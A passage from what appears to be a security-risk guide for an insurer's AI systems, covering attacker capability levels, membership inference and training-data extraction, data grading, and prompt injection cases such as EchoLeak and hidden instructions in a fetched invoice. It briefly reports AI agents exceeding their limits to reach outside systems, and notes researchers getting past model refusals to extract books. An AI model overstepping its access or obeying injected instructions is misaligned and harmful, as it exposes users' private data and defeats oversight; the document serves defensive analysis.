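Incident collections from 2025 and 2026 contain many reports but few well-documented attacks on models. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) list 93 distinct threats. Of these, 26 came from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies, 12 from the AI Incident Database, and 55 (59%) from academic papers. Even the 26 may overstate what criminals have done, because *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, which also drew mainly on ATLAS, found attacks staged by academics among supposedly real-world cases.

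*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports a growing number of incidents involving AI agents, based on the OECD's incident monitor, and many of these concerned security. Yet it describes documented attacks on systems in operation as relatively few. According to the paper, attackers still overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers' software to attacks optimised against a particular model.

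The two findings are compatible because the sources count different things. The OECD's monitor counts hazards (events that could have led to harm) as well as actual harm. Official lists of software flaws include flaws whether or not a criminal ever used them. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that exposed an AI agent's data, is on such a list, but its listing alone does not mean that anyone lost data. Reports also increase when more people use AI and when more journalists write about it.

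An incident database can show that a kind of attack has happened and, in a good report, how the attacker did it. It cannot give an insurer the probability of an attack on a system like its own, because that would require knowing how many similar systems exist, how many of them attackers targeted, and how many victims noticed and reported the attack.

Better reporting would help, but Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. EU law requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but they warn that this may be too short to trace an attack that builds up gradually. For example, an attacker might plant instructions in an agent's stored memory long before the instructions take effect.

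### How much access outsiders have

Another way to judge whether academic attacks are realistic is to ask companies what outsiders can access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) gave an anonymous, unpaid survey of 43 questions to people who build AI systems or prepare data for them. They recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities between 21 April and 6 July 2023. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question, and about half worked at companies with models already in use.

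The largest group of participants, 32.8%, let third parties send queries and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave them no access to training data, queries, weights or outputs, and 7.4% let them send queries but not see the outputs. These shares may be too low because a quarter of the participants skipped at least one of the relevant questions.

Access to training data was rarer. The data was closed to third parties for 71.6% of participants and public for 6.6%. But closed data can contain material that outsiders wrote. Of the participants with closed training data, only 47.1% used no public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from such sources. An attacker could poison this data on a public website before the company collected it.

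The limits on queries tended towards extremes:

| Queries a third party could send | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Among participants who allowed queries and described the limit, 70% allowed either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number. Published attacks don't match these limits well. Of the 11 closed-box evasion papers that Grosse and colleagues compared, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Such an attack would fail under a limit of fewer than 100 queries, while an attacker with no limit could use a far less efficient one.

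Open-box evasion was possible against only 4.1% of the participants' systems, compared with 34.6% for closed-box evasion. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' view that most attackers could not compute gradients, at least not directly. But 48.1% of participants fine-tuned third-party models, and if the original model is public, as with System B, an attacker can compute gradients on it instead.

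Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between a participant's knowledge of AI security and the access that outsiders had. Business needs may have determined that access instead. For example, an insurer has to keep its claim form open even if its staff understand evasion attacks well.

The results are now more than three years old. The sample leaned towards Europe and North America, and only 4.8% of participants, about 13 people, worked for companies in finance or insurance. Grosse and colleagues also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the survey gives little information about organisations that call a supplier's model. Nobody seems to have asked as many practitioners the same questions since. Many companies have since opened assistants like System B to the public, so the share that accepts outside queries has probably risen. The participants also reported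 only the access they knew about, so their answers would not include a forgotten test server.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 report, RAND ranked possible thieves of model weights by what they could bring to a single operation. It called the ranks operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026:

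| Level | People and time | Budget up to | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
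| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, several years | $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

The levels describe operations, so the same group can appear at more than one level. A skilled gang that sends the same attack to thousands of companies may be working at OC2, and the world's most capable states reserve OC5 operations for a few targets.

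Each capacity level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. RAND built the security levels from interviews with 32 experts and a review of past attacks. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each was for an operation at each capacity level, on a scale from 1 to 5. It first placed the defence against each method at the lowest level where the method scored above 1, then adjusted the results with the experts.

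SL1 consists of basic measures such as access controls and multifactor authentication. SL2 applies good industry practice throughout the organisation and keeps the weights off local devices. SL3 reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, makes copying difficult even for them, and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND is less confident about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

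SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that aims for SL2 because it does not expect attacks from organised criminals could therefore be unprotected against a departing employee who copies the weights.

RAND designed the framework only to prevent theft of the weights of the most advanced models, so it does not cover data poisoning or misuse through a legitimate interface. A fraudulent claimant needs almost no operational capacity, because anyone can fill in the insurer's form. For System A's inputs, the six-factor profile is therefore a better guide than an OC number.

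The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers, and they considered the feasibility of AI-specific methods highly uncertain. Most organisations can also act immediately against attackers at the low end of the scale. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to the theft of research ideas, their experts judged that even OC1 attackers could feasibly exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, or deceive staff. These methods succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes.

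### Attackers with AI tools

RAND defines its levels partly by human skill and time, and AI can now supply some of both. The best-studied example is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

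*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review published on 11 June 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit (the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw). Epoch AI combined about 15 tests that mostly measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead.

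The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more partly because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the newer one improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

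For less skilled attackers, models' improved ability to write exploits probably matters more. Public lists describe thousands of known flaws, but turning a description into a working attack used to require a specialist. If a model can do it, system owners have less time to patch a flaw after it is announced.

A successful attack usually takes many steps. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported significant improvement on simulated attacks of this kind. In one simulation, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, AISI could not determine from these tests whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the results are better read as a minimum for what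 current models can do.

Criminals already use AI in this way. The security company Sysdig describes intruders who used AI to gain administrator access to cloud accounts within minutes, then used that access for LLMjacking. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, expects AI models to increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. AI tools lower *C* in the earlier formula, so attacks with smaller gains become worthwhile. They do not by themselves give an attacker an employee's account or a reason to attack.

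An attack may not require a person with a motive. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The owner of an affected system would have had trouble matching such an attack to any of the eight profiles above.

### Choosing the level to defend against

RAND does not tell organisations which level to choose. For each asset, an analyst can start by identifying the most capable attacker who would find stealing it worth the effort.

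A fraud ring could use System A's weights to test claim wordings in private until it found one that worked, although nobody else needs a model trained on this insurer's claims. In the earlier example, such wording let through 30 extra false claims a week, and the insurer took about ten weeks to notice. At $4,000 each, those 300 claims would bring in $1.2 million, which is enough to interest an OC3 group. Bribing an employee could cost the group far less than its $1 million limit. The insurer should therefore plan for OC3 and focus particularly on insiders.

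System B's customer records would interest the same kind of group, which could sell them or demand a ransom. Anyone can download the underlying open-weight model, so it needs no protection from theft, but the fine-tuned weights need protection to the extent that they reveal the 40,000 conversations used to train them.

The number of attempts matters as well as their quality. If an amateur attack had a 5% chance of success and 40 amateurs tried independently in a year, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts would not be independent, since many would exploit the same weakness, and correcting it would stop all the attempts that rely on it. This is a reason to finish the SL1 measures before paying for anything more elaborate.

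Because AI tools can make attackers more capable, it is sensible to assume somewhat more capability than RAND's 2024 categories describe. For example, an analyst might assume that an OC1 attacker can now carry out some of the software attacks that RAND associated with OC2, but still starts with the same access. RAND warned that the feasibility of some methods could change substantially over time.

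The insurer probably could not withstand a determined OC4 operation. It should state this in its risk records and name the manager who accepted the risk. It should reconsider accepting the risk if its business changes. For example, a contract to insure diplomats or soldiers would give foreign intelligence agencies a reason to want its customer records.

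## Grading the training data by what the model can reveal

How closely the insurer must guard System B's fine-tuned weights depends on how much of the 40,000 conversations someone could recover from them. The weights are only numbers, so nobody can read a customer's letter by opening the file. But the NCSC calls a model "a representation of the data on which it was trained" and advises owners to destroy it in a way that suits the sensitivity of that data. The analyst therefore grades each training set's sensitivity, then decides whether the weights should have the same grade.

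### Memorisation

A model has memorised a training record when its weights hold information about that record in particular, beyond the general patterns in the data. System A should learn that claims reported months late are false more often than others. If it has also learned that one lighthouse keeper's claim for a stolen telescope was false, it has memorised that claim. Training can produce both because it reduces the error on every example, including those that fit no pattern. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites theory and experiments suggesting that a model may need to memorise some records to reach its best accuracy on new data. An owner should therefore expect some memorisation even in a well-made model.

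Repetition increases memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work linking memorisation to model size and to the number of copies of a text in the training data. The insurer's standard greeting appears thousands of times in System B's training set, but memorising it is harmless. A customer who pasted the same complaint and bank details into a dozen conversations is at more risk.

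Rare records are also vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset, repeating an experiment by Feldman and Zhang, who had found that unusual examples affect a model far more than typical ones. They compared the error on each image when it was in the training set and when it was not. The difference was tiny for some images and large for others. Customers whose records stand out in this way, such as those with a rare illness, are often also the easiest to identify.

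The NCSC warns that a model with too much capacity for its dataset (roughly, too many adjustable numbers) may perform well and still be more likely to memorise the data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with this warning in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. An attacker could identify more of the training texts when the researchers enlarged the model without adding data, but they found no steady trend when they increased both together.

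Overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples much better than new ones, has a similar effect, and accuracy figures can hide it. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained an image classifier that was right on 99.94% of its training images and 93.63% of new ones. But its average loss, a measure of error that accounts for confidence, was 71 times higher on the new images.

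### Membership inference step by step

Membership inference is the most general form of leakage, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), and stronger attacks recover part or all of a record. An attacker must already have the record to use membership inference, so the attack does harm only when the record's presence in the training set is itself revealing.

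Suppose the insurer also trained a classifier that sorts proven frauds by type, using only claims that it had proved false. A journalist has a copy of a politician's claim and wants to know whether it was among them. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues would work as follows:

1. The journalist collects similar claims and trains many stand-in models, called shadow models. Half have the politician's claim in their training data and half do not.
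2. The journalist runs the claim through every shadow model and notes the confidence *p* that each gives to the correct fraud type. Converting *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) spreads out the values near 0 and 1, so that they roughly follow a bell curve.
3. For the models trained with the claim, the journalist calculates the average μ₁ and spread σ₁ of the converted values. For those trained without it, the journalist calculates μ₀ and σ₀.
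4. The journalist submits the claim to the insurer's model and converts its confidence in the same way, which gives a value *x*.
5. The journalist then calculates how much better the first curve explains *x* than the second does:

Λ = *N*(*x*; μ₁, σ₁²) / *N*(*x*; μ₀, σ₀²)

Here *N* is the height of the bell curve at *x*. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the journalist concludes that the claim was in the training set.

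For example, the shadow models trained with the claim might centre on 99% confidence, and those trained without it on 80%. These convert to about 4.6 and 1.4. If the insurer's model gives 98%, which converts to 3.9, and both curves have a spread of 1, then Λ is about 18.

The comparison matters because some records are easy to classify. Almost any competent model would recognise a textbook staged accident with 98% confidence, whether or not it had trained on that claim. An older, simpler attack makes no allowance for this and treats every record with a low loss as part of the training data. When Carlini and colleagues tried it, the attack was right 60% of the time on average, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its results should have been most reliable.

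### Why average accuracy misleads

Average accuracy weights every answer equally, but an attacker may need only a few reliable ones. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first would be useful to an attacker.

They therefore judge an attack by its true-positive rate (the share of members that it identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly names). The proportion of members among the people tested, π, also matters. If an attack names someone as a member, the chance that it is right is

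π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. The first row below shows a hypothetical attack that correctly identifies 60% of members and 60% of non-members. The other two rows use rates that Carlini and colleagues measured for their attack on a standard image classifier.

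| Attack | Members correctly named | Non-members wrongly named | Share of named people who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |
| Likelihood ratio, FPR of 0.1% and TPR of 8.4% | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| Likelihood ratio, FPR of 0.001% and TPR of 2.2% | 22 | 1 | 96% |

At the strictest setting, the likelihood-ratio attack has an average accuracy of only about 51%, but it is the attack that would worry the 22 people. The formula also applies to the politician's case. If only 1% of the claims the journalist might have tested were in the training set, a ratio of 18 would raise the probability of membership to about 15%, which is too low to justify publication.

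### How well membership inference works

Carlini and colleagues found that the success of their attack varied greatly with the data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 27.6% of training-set members for a classifier that sorts images into 100 classes, but only 1.4% for a small language model. At the same false-positive rate, most of the eight earlier attacks they tested found hardly any members.

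Jebreel and Sánchez argue that such tests overstate the danger because the target models were unusually overconfident about their training data. They repeated the attack with 256 shadow models and added common measures against overfitting, such as varying the training images. For one dataset, the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell to 0.5% when they also started from a model already trained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the first measures, and to 97% with the pretrained model.

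They also made the attacker choose the threshold using only the shadow models, since an outsider cannot see the real model's scores for known members. When they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% against the model trained with measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. At that rate, if one person in 100 was a member, a positive result was right about 67% of the time. The records the attack picked out at such strict settings also changed considerably between training runs, so an owner who wants to find the most exposed customers should not rely on a single test.

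Language models have been harder to study because the attack requires training many of them. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (roughly, weights), on up to 50 million web texts each. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The AUC never reached 0.7 with 128 reference (shadow) models and a single training pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size.

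More passes over the training data made the models easier to attack. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This matters for System B because organisations often make several passes over a small dataset when fine-tuning. The low figures for a single pass may therefore apply more to the original model than to the insurer's conversations.

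Defenders also cannot rely on attackers lacking the compute to train shadow models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that trains no reference models and needs only two model runs per text. It focuses on the places where the model predicts the next word wrongly, which reveal more about whether the text was in the training data than correct predictions do.

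### Extracting text

An attacker can extract training data without already having the whole record. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether the model continues with the other 50.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage and counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. These were their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

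| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers had to get past refusals in Claude and GPT-4.1, but the other two models complied directly. They used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them by risk. Developers have since replaced all four models, but the results show that users can extract large amounts of memorised text from a commercial service despite its safeguards.

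Harry Potter was a favourable case for extraction. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an openly available model was already known to have memorised, and most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less. A private letter that appears once in the training data is much harder to extract than a novel with many copies online.

A model's refusals are a poor reason to give its weights a lower grade. Liu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and concluded that this training hid memorised text without removing it.

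Other studies have overstated memorisation by counting text that any good model could predict. A language model that completes "Thank you for contacting" with "us" has not necessarily remembered a customer's email. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by running the same test on similar text from outside the training data. On ten-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen text about 24% as often as training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictability.

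The insurer can use this method if it holds a random sample of conversations out of the training data before fine-tuning. The number of held-out conversations limits how strict the test can be, because *N* of them cannot support a false-positive rate below 1 / (*N* + 1), so a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

Memorised text is not always extractable. For books in Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage could show memorisation even if the model's chance of producing it was as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. Nobody could obtain such a passage by prompting the model repeatedly. But someone who has the weights can calculate the probability of any text directly, so a thief with a list of possible policy numbers could check which one has an unusually high probability under the model.

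Hayes and colleagues found a similar gap between membership and extraction. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack scored highest, 713 were in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An owner who tests only for extraction could therefore miss a membership risk.

### Differential privacy

Measures against overfitting usually reduce leakage, but they do not guarantee a limit on it. Differential privacy guarantees a limit by adding randomness to training so that no single record can have much effect on the result.

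Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The smaller epsilon (ε) is, the more alike the two sets of probabilities must be. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 they are identical, and the model reveals nothing about whether the record was there. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the ε limit fails, and owners usually set it far below one divided by the number of records.

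This definition also limits membership inference. If *S* is the set of models that would lead an attacker to answer "member", the formula becomes

TPR ≤ exp(ε) × FPR + δ

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, an attack can identify at most 0.27% of members at ε = 1 and 0.74% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the calculated limit is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. The 8.4% that Carlini and colleagues achieved would be impossible at ε = 1 or ε = 2.

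The guarantee applies to whatever the owner counts as one record. If System B's training protects each conversation with ε = 1, the limit for a customer with five conversations is exp(5), or about 148. To protect customers equally, the insurer would have to treat everything from one customer as a single record. Differential privacy also leaves general patterns intact. If System A learns that late claims are often false, it will apply this to anyone who claims late, whether or not their earlier claims were in the training data.

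The usual method changes how training adjusts the weights. It calculates the adjustment from each example separately, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, sums them and adds random noise to the total. Shrinking limits the influence of an unusual record, and the noise hides the remaining influence.

Both steps also remove useful information. Jebreel and Sánchez regard ε ≤ 1 as the range in which differential privacy gives meaningful protection, but they note that it requires much more computing and inevitably makes models less useful, which has limited its adoption.

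Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, with differential privacy from the start, at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of training passages and detected no memorised continuations. The privacy protection reduced the model's performance, which they reported was roughly that of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. Because the guarantee covers one sequence, it is weaker for a fact that appears in many documents.

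An organisation that fine-tunes could instead start from an ordinary open-weight model and apply differential privacy only to its own data. This would protect the insurer's customers with less loss of quality, but not people whose details were in the original developer's data.

### A procedure for grading the weights

The insurer might use four grades: public, internal, confidential and restricted. The restricted grade would cover information that could seriously harm someone, such as medical details or an accusation of fraud.

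The analyst first classifies the records and gives the dataset the grade of its most sensitive ones. An average would be misleading, because a model often memorises the unusual records that need the most protection. The grade belongs on the dataset's data card, where a team that later wants to reuse the data will see it.

The grade also depends on whether revealing membership alone would harm anyone. For System A it would do little harm, because membership shows only that a person once made a claim, and the attacker must already have most of that claim's details. For the classifier trained on proven frauds, revealing membership would amount to an accusation of fraud. The same customer record can therefore need different grades in different datasets.

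The analyst then considers what the records reveal together. Several conversations, each harmless on its own, may show that a customer is ill, separated and short of money. A model can also reveal facts about the dataset as a whole. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists this as a separate attack called property inference. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on computer logs that could reveal whether the machines had received certain security updates. In the insurer's case, a fraud ring could learn from System A's weights which kinds of claim usually pass. The dataset may therefore have a higher grade than any single record in it.

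Finally, the analyst decides whether the weights get the same grade as the training data. The safest rule is to give them the highest grade from the earlier steps unless the owner has evidence for a lower one. If a model was trained on several datasets, the most sensitive one determines the grade. Backups, compressed copies and versions saved during training get the same grade as the final weights.

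Good evidence for a lower grade includes differential privacy with a small ε for each customer, or the removal of sensitive details before training. Replacing names with codes is weaker evidence, because an unusual accident can identify a person without a name. The insurer can also test its own model by attacking it, using full access to the weights and concentrating on rare and repeated records. But Cooper and colleagues warn that failing to extract a text is not evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, since another prompt or method might reveal it. A cautious owner might lower the grade by at most one level after several different attacks had failed.

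| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive records | Injuries and suspected fraud: restricted | Some health and bank details: restricted |
| Harm from membership alone | Low | Low |
| What the records reveal together | Which claims tend to pass: restricted | A customer's circumstances over time: restricted |
| Grade of the weights | Restricted | Restricted, or confidential if the insurer removes health and bank details first and its tests find no memorisation |

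System B's original model stays public. The grade covers only what the weights can reveal, and the assistant could still expose customers through its prompts, retrieval store or logs.

### Whether a model can be personal data

Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights can count as personal data. If they count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the insurer needs a legal basis for keeping them, may have to report their theft as a data breach, and may receive requests to erase people's data from them.

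Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. In its view, training turns text into fragments and statistical relationships that no longer refer to a particular person. Data protection law would then cover a system's inputs and outputs, but not the storage of the model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a less permissive position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To qualify, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident, must be insignificant. The assessment must cover all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

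The UK's Information Commissioner's Office points out in its AI guidance that some models contain training records by design. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, stores past examples and compares each new case with them.

A similar argument is under way in copyright law. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar claim. A German court has since ruled against OpenAI, finding that memorised text inside a model can be an infringing copy. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal. The ruling does not decide the data protection question, because copyright protects an author's wording, while data protection law covers information about people.

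Hamburg's general claim is hard to reconcile with the extraction of nearly a whole novel, since the text must be in the weights in some form. But that result does not show that anyone could recover a private person's details from a single letter among billions of documents. The Board's case-by-case test allows for this difference, and it requires much the same evidence as lowering a grade does.

The insurer fine-tuned System B on a small set of its own customers' conversations, so it should assume the weights are personal data until its tests give good reason to think otherwise. If a customer asks the insurer to erase a conversation, deleting it from the training set will not remove its influence on the existing weights. The insurer would have to fine-tune the original model again without that conversation, so it needs a record of which conversations went into each version.

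## Grading the data the system handles in use

System B's weights change only when the insurer trains a new version, but customers give the assistant new personal details all day. The data the system handles in use includes customers' questions, the system prompt, the records that the software looks up, the keys and passwords it uses to reach other programs, conversation logs, feedback, and any copies that suppliers keep. Most of this data never enters a training set. Someone who steals it gets the original text without having to extract it from a model.

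### Following one request

The analyst can find most of the copies by following one request from start to finish. Suppose a customer logs in and asks System B whether their policy covers a burst pipe they reported last week.

1. The browser sends the question to the insurer's application, which saves it in the customer's chat history.
2. The application searches the retrieval store and fetches the customer's policy, the claim and a plumber's invoice.
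3. The application joins the system prompt, the question and the fetched text, and sends the result to the model. The model's server may keep it for a short time to speed up the next reply.
4. The reply goes to the customer and into the chat history.
5. The application writes the question, the fetched text and the reply to the log.
6. The customer marks the answer as unhelpful, and a feedback tool sends the whole conversation to the customer service team.
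7. That night, a backup program copies the chat history, the log and the feedback.

For each copy of the data, the analyst records who holds it, how long they keep it and what deletes it. If the only plan is for somebody to delete it eventually, the analyst should assume that it will be kept forever. Diagrams show only planned copies, so it also helps to put an invented phrase in a test question and search every system for it a week later to find any others.

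Suppliers hold some copies of the data. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a public storage area belonging to 302.ai, a company that resells access to many developers' models. It held more than 144,000 chat logs, including conversations from a sex doll manufacturer's customer support chatbot. Deleting the manufacturer's own copies would not have protected those customers. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, researchers found the files in early August 2026 and the company secured them a month later, but nobody outside the company knows how long they had been open. The analyst's list should therefore include the retention period in each supplier's contract.

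Users can also create copies through features that work as designed. Anthropic's chatbot Claude lets a user turn a conversation into a public web page, and search engines indexed some of these pages. Business Standard's *Why publicly shared AI chats can become privacy nightmare for enterprises* cites media reports that the indexed pages included medical information and employees' performance reviews. Anthropic had discouraged search engines from crawling the pages but had reportedly left out a standard instruction that keeps a page out of search results.

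### Grading disclosure and alteration separately

The insurer can grade disclosure on the same four-grade scale it uses for its training data. Alteration needs a separate grade because it can do far more or far less harm than disclosure of the same data. Anyone may read the insurer's policy wordings, so disclosing them does no harm. But if somebody edited the stored copy to say falsely that a policy covers floods, the assistant would misinform every customer who asked about flood cover.

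The insurer's first attempt might look like this:

| Data | Current retention | Harm of disclosure | Harm of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 12 months, plus 90 days in backups | Restricted | Moderate: a false record of what the insurer told a customer |
| System prompt | Every version, indefinitely | Internal | High: affects every reply |
| Policy wordings in the retrieval store | Until replaced | Public | High: wrong statements about cover |
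| Customer records in the retrieval store | While the customer has a policy | Restricted | High: wrong decisions about a customer |
| Keys and passwords | Replaced every 90 days | Restricted | Moderate: the assistant stops working |
| Log | No limit set | Restricted | High: an intruder could erase the evidence |
| Feedback | 12 months | Restricted | Low, unless the insurer trains on it |
| Suppliers' copies | Set by contract | Same as the original | Depends on whether the insurer ever reads them back |

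The system prompt gets a low disclosure grade only if it contains no secrets. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists the theft of hidden instructions as one of two main types of prompt injection, so the insurer should write the prompt assuming that customers will read it. Keys and passwords belong in the application, outside the model's input.

Altering data can do serious harm even when nothing leaks. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that sorts alerts for a security team. An attacker plants text where the assistant will look it up, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst sees it.

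An attacker may also be able to read and alter the same store. Researchers at NebuSec found that a malicious web page could let them read and rewrite the conversations and memories a user had stored with Muse, Meta's AI assistant, including what the user had told Muse to remember. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that Meta fixed the flaws before the researchers published their findings, and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited them.

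System A has fewer kinds of data in use, but its log also needs the restricted grade. A fraud ring that obtained the scores together with the claims could see which wordings pass. Anyone who could change a score before a claims handler saw it could get a false claim paid without fooling the classifier.

### How prompt injection turns read access into a leak

An assistant can answer questions about private records only if it can read them. An outsider can use prompt injection to make the assistant put private information from those records somewhere the outsider can see it. Security specialists call a program misused this way a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

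Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal private data through an AI assistant: the assistant has access to the data, it reads text in which the attacker can place instructions, and it has a way to send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak, but the assistant can still do other damage. For example, an assistant that cannot send data out may still give its user a false answer.

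System B meets all three conditions in two ways. In the direct case, the attacker is a customer who types instructions into the chat and could receive private data in the reply. The insurer can't block customers' messages or the assistant's replies without switching off the assistant, so it can only restrict the private data. The search software does this by limiting access to the logged-in customer's own records.

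This limit gives less protection in the indirect case. Suppose the plumber's invoice contains hidden instructions. The customer is allowed to see every record the assistant fetches, so checking the customer's permissions reveals no problem. The reply goes to the customer, so the plumber needs another way to receive the data, such as a link or image in the reply that makes the customer's browser contact the plumber's server. The insurer could close that route by allowing only plain text and links to its own site in replies.

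### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of an indirect leak is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats each employee is allowed to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that one email from outside an organisation could make Copilot send out internal data.

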